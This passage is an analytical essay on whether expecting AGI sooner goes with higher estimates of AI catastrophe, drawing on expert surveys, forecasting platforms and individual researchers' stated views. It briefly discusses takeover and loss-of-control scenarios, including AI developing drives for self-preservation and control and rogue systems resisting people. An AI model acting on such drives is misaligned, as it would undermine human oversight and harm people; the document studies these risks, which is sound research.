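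One comparison between groups suggests that the link is not strong. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. But their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as for those who had studied in North America or elsewhere. Respondents had to assume that the technology would exist, and the question set no deadline, so neither a higher chance of arrival nor a longer exposure could have raised anyone's answer. The groups could still differ modestly despite their equal medians, because many people choose round numbers such as 5%.

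The same researchers were divided on whether slower progress would be better. When the survey asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% chose a faster one. If most of them had thought early arrival made AI much more dangerous, more would presumably have chosen a slower pace, though some may have weighed the danger against earlier benefits.

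### AI as a tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find the beliefs behind these differences. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement with five of the statements.

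| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

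Overall, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation between this answer and the view that the risks are overstated was 0.33, so one accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. But the first answer depends on how early people think it is worth worrying as well as on when they expect AGI, so two people who both expect it in 2060 could answer differently. The judgment about when to worry overlaps with the view that the risks are overstated, so that view probably has a weaker correlation with expected dates alone.

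Judging by each profession's averages, differences between professions produce roughly a third of the association, almost entirely because the safety researchers rejected both statements. Their averages fit a group of just seven people, most of whom came from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Among people in the same profession, the correlation would be about 0.25. Industry staff slightly reversed the expected pattern, since they thought AGI was a little closer than academics did but were more likely to call the risks overstated.

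Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think people can switch off any that misbehave, and consider the risks overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field mapped the clusters using the most strongly correlated answers, which did not include responses to the statement that AGI is too far away. In this sample, concern about AI was more closely related to what people thought AI would be like than to when they expected it.

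Field also reports a strong link between concern and *desired* timelines, meaning when respondents thought people should build AGI rather than when they expected it. Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI sooner, so those with short desired timelines were less worried. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn AI off (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted anyone to build it disagreed (1.8). Desired timelines had almost no correlation with the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about (r = 0.09, not statistically significant).

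### How a shared belief can create a correlation

Suppose 120 people fall into Field's two camps, and each person's risk estimate depends only on their camp. The numbers are invented.

| | See AI as an agent | See AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI early | 40 people | 20 people |
| Expect AGI late | 20 people | 40 people |
| Risk estimate, whatever the date | 30% | 3% |

Those who expect AGI early give an average risk of 21%, and those who expect it late give 12%. The correlation is 0.33, the same as in Field's survey. But if new evidence convinced all 60 people in the second row that AGI was coming soon, without changing their view of what AI is, nobody's risk estimate would change and the average would remain 16.5%.

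If a shared belief explains the link between early dates and high risk, that link would disappear among people who agree about the belief. To test this, a survey would have to ask respondents when they expect advanced AI, how high they think the risk is, and whether they hold the belief.

### Which beliefs might be responsible

The belief that AI will automate its own research could plausibly lead people to both early AGI dates and high risk estimates. Such AI could speed up the remaining work on AGI, and it could leave little time between the first dangerous systems and systems nobody can control. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median researcher gave about even odds that an argument for such an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 5%, so taking the idea seriously does not by itself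 produce a high risk estimate.

A small survey from October 2022, mostly of blog readers interested in AI risk, offers more direct support. Eleven of the 37 people whose answers are public described themselves as at least marginally expert. They expected catastrophe sooner than the full group did (a median of 2045 instead of 2054), and self-described experts also gave it a higher average probability if AI is invented (52% instead of 42%). The largest disagreements were about escalation from serious harm to permanent disempowerment. The experts thought this was more likely than the others did, and they expected it to take a median of one year, compared with 6.5 years. Early dates, high risks and an expectation of rapid escalation occurred together, but 11 people are too few to establish a pattern.

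Trust in trends could also affect people's answers about both timing and risk. Extending recent progress gives early dates for AGI, and extending it further gives systems far beyond human ability, which people may be unable to control. In Field's survey, people who thought existing methods could produce AGI were less likely to call it too far away to worry about (r = −0.31). Some respondents strongly objected to extrapolation in the passages Field gave them. One complained that the writers "extrapolate naively" and said that the same reasoning about Moore's law would eventually imply impossibly small transistors. Another compared the approach to predicting human-level intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

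But trusting trends doesn't necessarily make someone worried. AI systems have not caused a global catastrophe so far, and a person could just as easily extend that record to conclude that future systems will probably be safe.

There is stronger evidence that willingness to follow arguments with many steps leads to high risk estimates than that it leads people to expect AGI early. The case for catastrophe depends on a series of claims about systems that don't exist yet, and some cases for early AGI also have several steps, from computing power to human-level ability and then to automated research. Concerned participants in the 2023 debate gave such arguments more weight than skeptics did, but both groups thought powerful AI was about equally likely by 2100. In the October 2022 survey, respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 42%, but their answers to the separate steps of Carlsmith's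 argument implied only 22%. Part of that difference came from how the answers were averaged. Even so, people's risk estimates can depend heavily on how the argument is presented, without any change in when they expect AGI.

The last candidate is membership in a community that worries about AI. Members may pick up early dates and high risk estimates from the same colleagues and reading, and people who already hold both views have more reason to join. Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, were less likely to call the risks overstated (r = −0.23). Field suggests some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people could equally have read about alignment because they were already worried.

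Field ran a more direct test of the effect of reading by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that any passage had an effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of how years in a community might affect someone's level of concern.

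The survey by Grace and colleagues has the same problem of cause and effect. Among researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues note that concern may lead people to think more about the subject. They also report a median of 5% both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less, which would be impossible if 71% of the first group had answered above 10%. So neither result reliably shows how much thinking about AI changes people's views.

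### How selection can hide a link

Surveys of people who already worry about AI can make the link between dates and risk look weaker than it is. In the next invented example, the population has four groups of equal size, and everyone would raise their risk estimate if they came to expect AGI earlier.

| Risk estimate | Expect AGI early | Expect AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 40% | 30% |
| Optimists | 20% | 5% |
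| Average of everyone | 30% | 17.5% |
| Average of those who give at least 20% | 30% | 30% |

In the whole population, the correlation between expecting AGI early and giving a high risk estimate is 0.48. If only people who put the risk at 20% or higher attended a conference on AI safety, the optimists who expect AGI late would be absent, and the only attendees who expect it late would be pessimists. A survey of the attendees would find no correlation, even though changing when any attendee expects AGI would still change their risk estimate.

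Something similar may have weakened the correlation in the February 2026 survey. Readers of the results pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that many people concerned about present-day harms call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting. The respondents' AGI dates also spanned only 18 years. If dates in a wider population were twice as spread out and the relationship between dates and risk were otherwise the same, the correlation would be about −0.46, and dates would account for 21% of the variation. But the relationship couldn't stay the same over many decades, because a fall of 1.6 percentage points a year would reduce a 25% risk to zero in about 16 years.

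*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on existential risk at Harvard gave a mean risk of 50.5% before it began. AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be unusually concerned.

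Small samples also make it hard to measure the correlation between timelines and risk estimates. The AI safety company Conjecture (2023) asked its staff about both AGI timelines and extinction risk, and 23 people answered. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6.

The AI Impacts data should suffer less from these problems, because the group invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. But only 15% responded, and some people stayed away because of the subject. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

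It is unclear how common such refusals were. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought it implausible that worried researchers were two or three times as likely to respond as others, because the invitation said the survey was about progress in AI. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a long-standing interest in AI risk probably did not dominate the sample.

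## Stated risk since 2020, as expected dates moved closer

Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. If expecting AGI sooner makes people more worried, estimates of the risk should have risen too. How much they should have risen depends on the period they cover. Suppose someone thinks AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe soon after it arrives, whatever the date. In 2020 they gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and by 2026 they had raised those chances to 50% and 95%. Their estimate of the risk over the next ten years would more than triple, from 3% to 10%, but their estimate of the risk by 2100 would rise only from 18% to 19%. The estimate for 2100 should rise noticeably only if they also think AGI is more dangerous when it arrives early.

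### AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The AI Impacts surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues are the longest series of estimates covering both when advanced AI will arrive and the risk of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues compare three of these surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
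| Even chance that machines can outperform humans in every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |

In the 14 months between the last two surveys, the date for outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059.) The median risk stayed the same, and the mean fell by about a third. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline, because the drop in the share answering 10% or more is about four times its standard error. Researchers also gave extremely good outcomes a slightly lower average probability, so their expectations seem to have become more moderate in general. Between 2016 and 2022, the date hardly changed, but the median probability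 of an extremely good outcome halved.

Researchers answered on the assumption that such machines would exist, and the question set no deadline for the bad outcome. The steady median is therefore evidence only about whether they think the technology itself is more dangerous if it arrives early.

Even if expecting AGI sooner does raise people's estimates of the risk, the median might not show it. In the 2022 forecasting thread, the typical respondent's estimate was about half as high if AGI arrived roughly 40 years later. At that rate, moving the date 13 years closer would multiply the estimate by 1.25. A 5% estimate would become 6.3%, which many people would still report as 5%. The mean is harder to reconcile with that rate, because 14% should have become about 17.5%.

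The surveys also asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without telling respondents to assume anything about AI's arrival. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% for AI causing this in any way and 10% for it happening after people lose control of AI. These questions had no deadline, but a version added in 2023 was limited to the next 100 years and also had a median of 5%.

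### Sampling, framing and round numbers

Each survey reached a largely different set of people. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, and in 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. Respondents from the new and old venues had similar opinions, so the expansion probably explains neither the earlier dates nor the lower mean. The samples have other biases. For example, according to the AI Impacts FAQ, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But such a bias distorts a comparison between years only if it changes between them.

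The wording of the question has a large effect on the dates. The surveys asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and asked others for the probability that it would be reached by certain years. In 2023 the first version implied a wait of 17 years for machines that outperform humans at every task, and the second implied 34. In 2022 the waits were 29 and 46 years. The two versions therefore differed by 17 years in each survey, which is more than the 12 years by which the wait shortened between surveys. But the wait shortened by the same amount in both versions, so wording doesn't explain the shift toward earlier dates.

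The table shows a bigger inconsistency between two milestones that sound nearly the same. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years after they could do every task. A researcher who was thinking of the later date when answering the risk question may not have felt that anything was about to happen.

The median risk is a crude measure because so many respondents answer 5% or 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If another 3% had done so, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%, and the 2023 result would have looked like a sharp fall. A slightly different survey in 2019 produced a median of 2%, so the median has varied more than the three identical results suggest.

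AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people write 5% when they mean a tiny chance, since someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a good reason to think respondents see a real risk, but it doesn't show that they could distinguish a 5% risk from a 6% one.

### Surveys after 2023

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports a fourth survey, from December 2024. Expected dates had evidently moved closer again, but progress was still much faster than the researchers expected. Benjamin Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September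 2026.

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, however, and someone can want to slow down because of job losses or misuse without expecting a catastrophe.

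### Experts in 2022 and 2026

Experts in the 2022 tournament and on the 2026 panel estimated the chance of nearly the same disaster, AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The tournament's median AI expert gave it a 12% chance by 2100. The panel's median expert gave it a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Weighting the scenarios by the chances panelists seemed to give them puts the panel's overall estimate between about 4% and 8%, one-third to two-thirds below the tournament figure. On its face, this suggests that experts became less worried during four years of very fast progress.

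The comparison can't support that conclusion. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, so their medians are imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% around their 3% median for extinction, and the 12% figure is probably uncertain too. The 2026 panel is much larger, but more than half of its members are economists or policy researchers, who may never have been as worried as the AI specialists who joined a tournament on existential risk.

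The experts' expected dates also did not clearly move closer. The tournament's AI experts expected advanced AI in 2046, and the 2026 panel expected AGI, under a stricter definition, in 2050. If expected dates drive risk estimates, two groups with similar dates should give similar estimates, and a difference between their estimates provides little evidence about the effect of an earlier date.

Superforecasters would be a better test, because their median date moved from 2060 in the tournament to 2047 in the panel. In 2022 they gave a 2.13% chance of this disaster, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary includes only the experts' medians for the 2026 version. The panel surveys largely the same people every month, so asking the catastrophe questions again in a year or two would show whether members who had moved their AGI dates closer had also raised their risk estimates.

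### Metaculus

Between 2023 and 2025, forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. The site also has forecasts of existential risk for different arrival periods, which can be used to estimate how much the forecasters' stated risk should have risen. Linear interpolation between the midpoints of those periods gives a risk of about 24% for AGI in 2039 and 38% for AGI in 2031. This estimate is rough because it treats the median date as certain. Still, a 14-point rise would be much easier to detect than the one or two points expected for the median AI researcher.

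Testing that prediction would require Metaculus forecasts of catastrophe from both 2023 and 2025, preferably by the same people. Changes in the expected date alone don't show that forecasters became more worried.

### Individual forecasters

People often publicly update their expected date for advanced AI or their risk estimate without updating the other, which makes it hard to track how the two are related over time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of the computing power needed for transformative AI gave a median of 2052, and by 2022 her own median was 2040, but these figures concern only dates. Joseph Carlsmith raised his risk estimate from 5% to over 10% without publicly updating his timeline. A higher chance of arrival could explain only part of that increase.

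Even forecasters who consider dates carefully may have had little reason to raise their overall risk estimates since 2022. Eli Lifland's estimate depended only weakly on the arrival date, and Daniel Kokotajlo already expected AGI so soon that his forecast date could not move much earlier.

Expected dates have also moved in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists as further reading a news story headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Someone who now expects a catastrophe later does not necessarily think it less likely. In the invented example at the start of this section, a delay of a few years would cut the risk for the next decade but leave the risk for the century almost unchanged.

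Several prominent warnings in 2026 were about the near future. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano's "now" suggests his view had changed, and near-term risk should rise most when AGI seems closer. But neither statement includes an earlier estimate for the same period, so the size of any change is unknown.

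In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, but he attached no deadline. He could therefore be far more pessimistic than Hubinger or hardly more so. If Hubinger's 10% risk for the decade applied to every decade, it would add up to 54% by 2100. But if nearly all the danger comes when AI first surpasses humans, Hubinger's estimate for the century might be only slightly higher than 10%.

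People repeating these estimates can easily get the deadline wrong. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly, then restates it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% estimate would imply only about 4% by the end of 2030. Anyone comparing the restated figure with an older ten-year estimate would mistake the change in deadline for an increase in worry.

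### How far forecasts of progress fell short

Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little AI progress. This strengthens the case for expecting risk estimates to rise. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

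Some of the misses were large. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

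Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on software engineering and computer use, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd explains the later misses by saying that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he had often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

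These surprises give forecasters a reason to expect AGI sooner, but they are weaker evidence about the danger. This is especially true for the skeptics in the 2023 debate, who already expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would quickly transform the economy or take control from people. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026. A skeptic whose risk estimate is based on slow adoption of technology could have been badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still see little reason to change that estimate.

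### Why the estimates may not have moved

The AI Impacts surveys show little sign that researchers became more optimistic about alignment, which could have offset the effect of earlier expected dates. Respondents read a description by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of how an advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 57% rated this problem as harder than other problems in AI. The results in 2022 were similar, and respondents in both years considered the problem harder and more important than respondents in 2016 had. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

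Growing public attention is a more plausible reason for reassurance. The 2023 survey followed two widely publicized open letters on AI safety and the first government efforts to regulate advanced AI. Three concerned participants in that year's debate had lowered their estimates because of this kind of attention. If earlier dates would otherwise have multiplied the risk by 1.25, other news would have had to cut it by a fifth to keep the median at 5%, and by about half to lower the mean from 14% to 9%. Halving the risk would be a large effect for policies that governments had barely begun to write, and the survey had no question about whether respondents had changed their minds for this reason.

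Or most respondents may never have based their risk estimates on dates. Their answers to related questions were not very consistent. The median for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control was 10%, twice the 5% median for AI causing it in any way, although the first is only one form of the second. Different people answered the two questions, and a few answers can move a median from 5% to 10%, but the discrepancy appeared in both years. The median was also the same whether or not the question set a 100-year limit. That could be consistent if researchers expected nearly all the danger within a century, but their date of 2116 for automating every occupation makes this harder to believe.

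Their risk estimates are also hard to match with their stated worries. In 2023, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet when respondents rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came only seventh for "extreme" concern, behind problems including misinformation, inequality and biased hiring. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds such answers contradictory, since a 10% chance of extinction would seem to call for extreme concern. A respondent might reply that misinformation is far more likely and is already doing harm. Even so, the pattern suggests that many researchers use 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely but serious", and such a loose estimate would stay the same when the expected date moved by 13 years.

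This explanation fits the broad surveys better than it fits specialists. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave separate risks for separate arrival periods, so their estimates took dates into account. For people like them, a steady estimate for the century would more likely mean that their dates had changed little, that their risk estimates depended only weakly on dates, or that other news had offset the change in dates. To tell these apart, forecasters would have to publish dated estimates of both arrival and conditional risk, and say which had changed.

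## People who expect AI soon and fear it little, and the reverse

Some people expect advanced AI soon but think catastrophe unlikely, or the reverse, and their reasons can show which belief drives their level of concern. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope expected superintelligence "fairly soon" but put the chance of doom at 4% in an October 2023 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), gave a median date of about 2075 but wrote that everyone would die if AGI came. Expecting AI soon is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high risk estimate.

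Two people can't show how common these combinations are, especially since debates and podcasts tend to feature unusual views. But mild cases must be common, because the correlation between expected dates and risk estimates was only −0.25 in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. If both sets of answers were roughly bell-shaped, about 42% of respondents would have combined an earlier date than the median with a lower risk than the median, or a later date with a higher risk. With no correlation, the figure would have been 50%.

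Leaders of AI companies often expect AGI soon, but some also worry about its risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His company has also launched an institute to study questions about life after AGI, including safety (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In March 2025 Anthropic forecast AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is skeptical of that date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). The median estimate among the AI safety leaders was also 25%, but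 for a more specific outcome.

### Soon and unworried

Pope was optimistic mostly because he thought two training methods, used together, had probably solved alignment already. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. The other is training on examples of human behavior. By "solved" he meant that engineers knew how to make steady progress. He compared alignment to car suspension. A suspension from the 1960s would work badly in a modern sports car, but engineers in the 1960s already knew the principles and could expect to design better suspensions as cars improved.

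Shapira, who put the risk of doom by 2040 at about 50%, objected that RLHF works only while people can judge what they are rating. If a future model proposed a DNA sequence, a person might approve it without realizing it would kill everyone. Pope replied that a model couldn't become that good at biology without data distinguishing good work from bad, and that people would at least partly understand those distinctions. He concluded that developers could use the same data to shape the model's behavior. He also argued that an overseer can be less intelligent than the system it trains, because simple reward circuits in the human brain shape the values of much more sophisticated parts.

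Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. If so, GPT-4's good behavior, which Pope cited, is evidence about systems that people can still supervise. It supports Pope's view of the trend but doesn't test the case that worried Shapira.

The two also disagreed about how far AI could reason beyond its training data, though Pope questioned whether this would change the risk much. He reasoned that if AI generalized better than he expected, it might acquire unexpected abilities, but it would also learn more from feedback about how to behave. Shapira thought the dispute was central, because a system that could find a way to achieve any goal would be extremely hard to align.

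Pope and Nora Belrose made a related argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*. Developers can examine and adjust every parameter of an AI system and run many controlled experiments on it, which nobody can do with a human being. Belrose has said that the argument doesn't require AGI to resemble a language model, as long as developers can optimize it directly in this way. The essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes this figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, describes himself as much more pessimistic.

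Pope used to be more worried. Around 2019 he thought that AI would become a major force fairly quickly and that the default path would end badly, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024). Working with language models reduced his concern, and by February 2024 he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%, though that figure may cover a narrower set of outcomes than his earlier 4%. He still worried that governments and companies would use AI for censorship, or that it would stop social progress by locking in present values. He expected powerful AI soon both before and after he became less worried, so his concern didn't fall because he thought it would arrive later.

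Other researchers have become less worried for similar reasons. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He told Transformer that current models were better aligned than he had anticipated. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so an expectation that researchers will have more time can't explain the drop.

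### Late or undated, and alarmed

Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "AGI" to mean a system that can affect the world as humanity does, by discovering how to discover things and using the results to build powerful technology. In 2023 he gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years or so.

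He expected a long wait because he thought AGI needed several deep ideas about intelligence that nobody had yet found. More computing power speeds up progress only if the other necessary inputs grow too, and adding researchers does little when each idea depends on the one before. He also rejected the argument that AGI must be near because nothing obvious stands in its way. A bridge holds weight because someone worked out how to build it, not just because nothing prevents it from doing so.

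Benson-Tilsen thought language models had learned a great deal without learning to form concepts as people do. In the later dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argued that children work out what a chair is largely by themselves before attaching the word to it. He thought language models lacked this ability to originate ideas.

His case for danger is much shorter and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. He thought alignment was very hard and that nobody had good reason to believe any current idea would work. He also worried that people were confusing the belief that AGI is coming soon with the motivation to work together against the danger. If colleagues treat a late date as a lack of commitment, some people who expect AGI late may not say so, which would make the link between early dates and concern look stronger than it is.

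His dates have changed little. He later gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2045, and in November 2025 he was still defending a late date in a debate (Shapira 2025, *DEBATE*). Both statements came before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He had said he would expect AGI much sooner if AI began producing new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. Solving a famous problem is impressive evidence of ability, but it may or may not require such concepts.

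Nate Soares also argues that the risk is high without giving a date. His *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* responds to Pope and Belrose that having a model's parameters is very different from understanding what they do. He thinks researchers could probably work out what happens inside AI systems eventually, but he worries that dangerous capabilities may come first. On this view, a later date helps only if researchers' understanding catches up in the extra time.

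The title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what AI would do rather than when people will build it. But Yudkowsky has also hinted at dates. One critic points out that he made a bet about the world ending by 2030, suggested that young children might not live to see kindergarten, and argued strongly against forecasts of around 2050. He and Soares show that someone can argue AI is dangerous without giving a date, but they don't show that people who expect AI late would accept the argument.

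### Comparing all four combinations

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil fit the usual pattern. In 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, reported that his median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the 2022 forecasting thread, Kokotajlo put the risk at 90% if AGI arrived in 2025–2030.

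In spring 2025, Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. That is later than many AI researchers predict, but he acknowledged that most people would consider it fast. In a conversation that Epoch AI published in March 2025, he and Matthew Barnett rejected the choice between utopia and doom and discussed how economic forces and many separate AI agents would shape the future. The two and a colleague later argued against the claim that current trends will probably lead to extinction.

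| | Pope | Kokotajlo | Benson-Tilsen | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date | A form of superintelligence possible by 2028 | Automated coder by mid-2028 | AGI around 2075 | Automated remote work around 2045 |
| Risk | 4% | 90% for AGI in 2025–2030 | Near certain if AGI comes | Doom unlikely |
| Difficulty of alignment | Fairly easy | Very hard to solve in time | Very hard, with no promising methods yet | Ordinary safety work will probably succeed |
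| Speed of change | Gradual | Sudden after an early AGI | Open-ended improvement once the missing ideas exist | Gradual and spread across the economy |
| Society's response | Aligned AI with far more computing power can defeat rogue systems | Few warnings and poorly prepared institutions | Little chance of a long agreement not to build AGI | Society and AI adapt to each other |

Pope's views are much closer to Erdil's than to Kokotajlo's, although Pope and Kokotajlo expect major advances at about the same time. Benson-Tilsen and Kokotajlo agree that alignment is very hard, although their forecasts for advanced AI are decades apart. Four people chosen for their contrasting views can't establish a general pattern, but each person's risk estimate depends more on their beliefs about alignment and society's response than on when they expect advanced AI.

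A late arrival date can be less reassuring to people who expect AI to advance suddenly. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describes an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. If AI develops that way, people might get few warnings that help them prepare, even over several decades. If progress is gradual, as Pope and Erdil expect, people can find and fix failures in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, makes this argument to Transformer. He thinks no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build and improve smoothly.

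People who agree about the technology can also disagree about the risk because they expect society to respond differently. In Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, which 80,000 Hours discusses in an interview with him, China steals a powerful model from an American company and makes the race between the two countries worse. Pope expected most people to oppose a rogue system because they don't want to die, and to have vastly more computing power than it would.

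The economist Robin Hanson, who put the chance of doom below 1% in a debate with Shapira, relies on more ordinary institutions. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he compares losing control of an AI to losing control of a company or a car, which matters less to bystanders if the owner has enough liability insurance to cover their losses. Insurance works only if the disaster leaves people who can pay and be paid, so it does little to address extinction. Hanson also sees little point in planning how to control AI long before anyone knows how it will work. This argument for delaying the planning would hold even if the eventual danger were large.

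### Would late dates hide even greater pessimism?

One could reply to these examples that pessimists with late dates would be even more pessimistic if they expected AGI soon. This is clearly true of Benson-Tilsen when the question is about risk by a near date. Even if AGI meant certain death, his 2023 timeline would imply only a 3–10% risk over the following 10 to 15 years. Pope's 4%, which had no stated deadline, falls within that range. A survey about the risk by the mid-2030s could therefore show the two agreeing, although Benson-Tilsen doubted that AGI would come by then and Pope doubted that it would do much harm. On that assumption of certain death, Benson-Tilsen's estimate would be 10 to 33 times higher if he became sure that AGI would arrive in that period.

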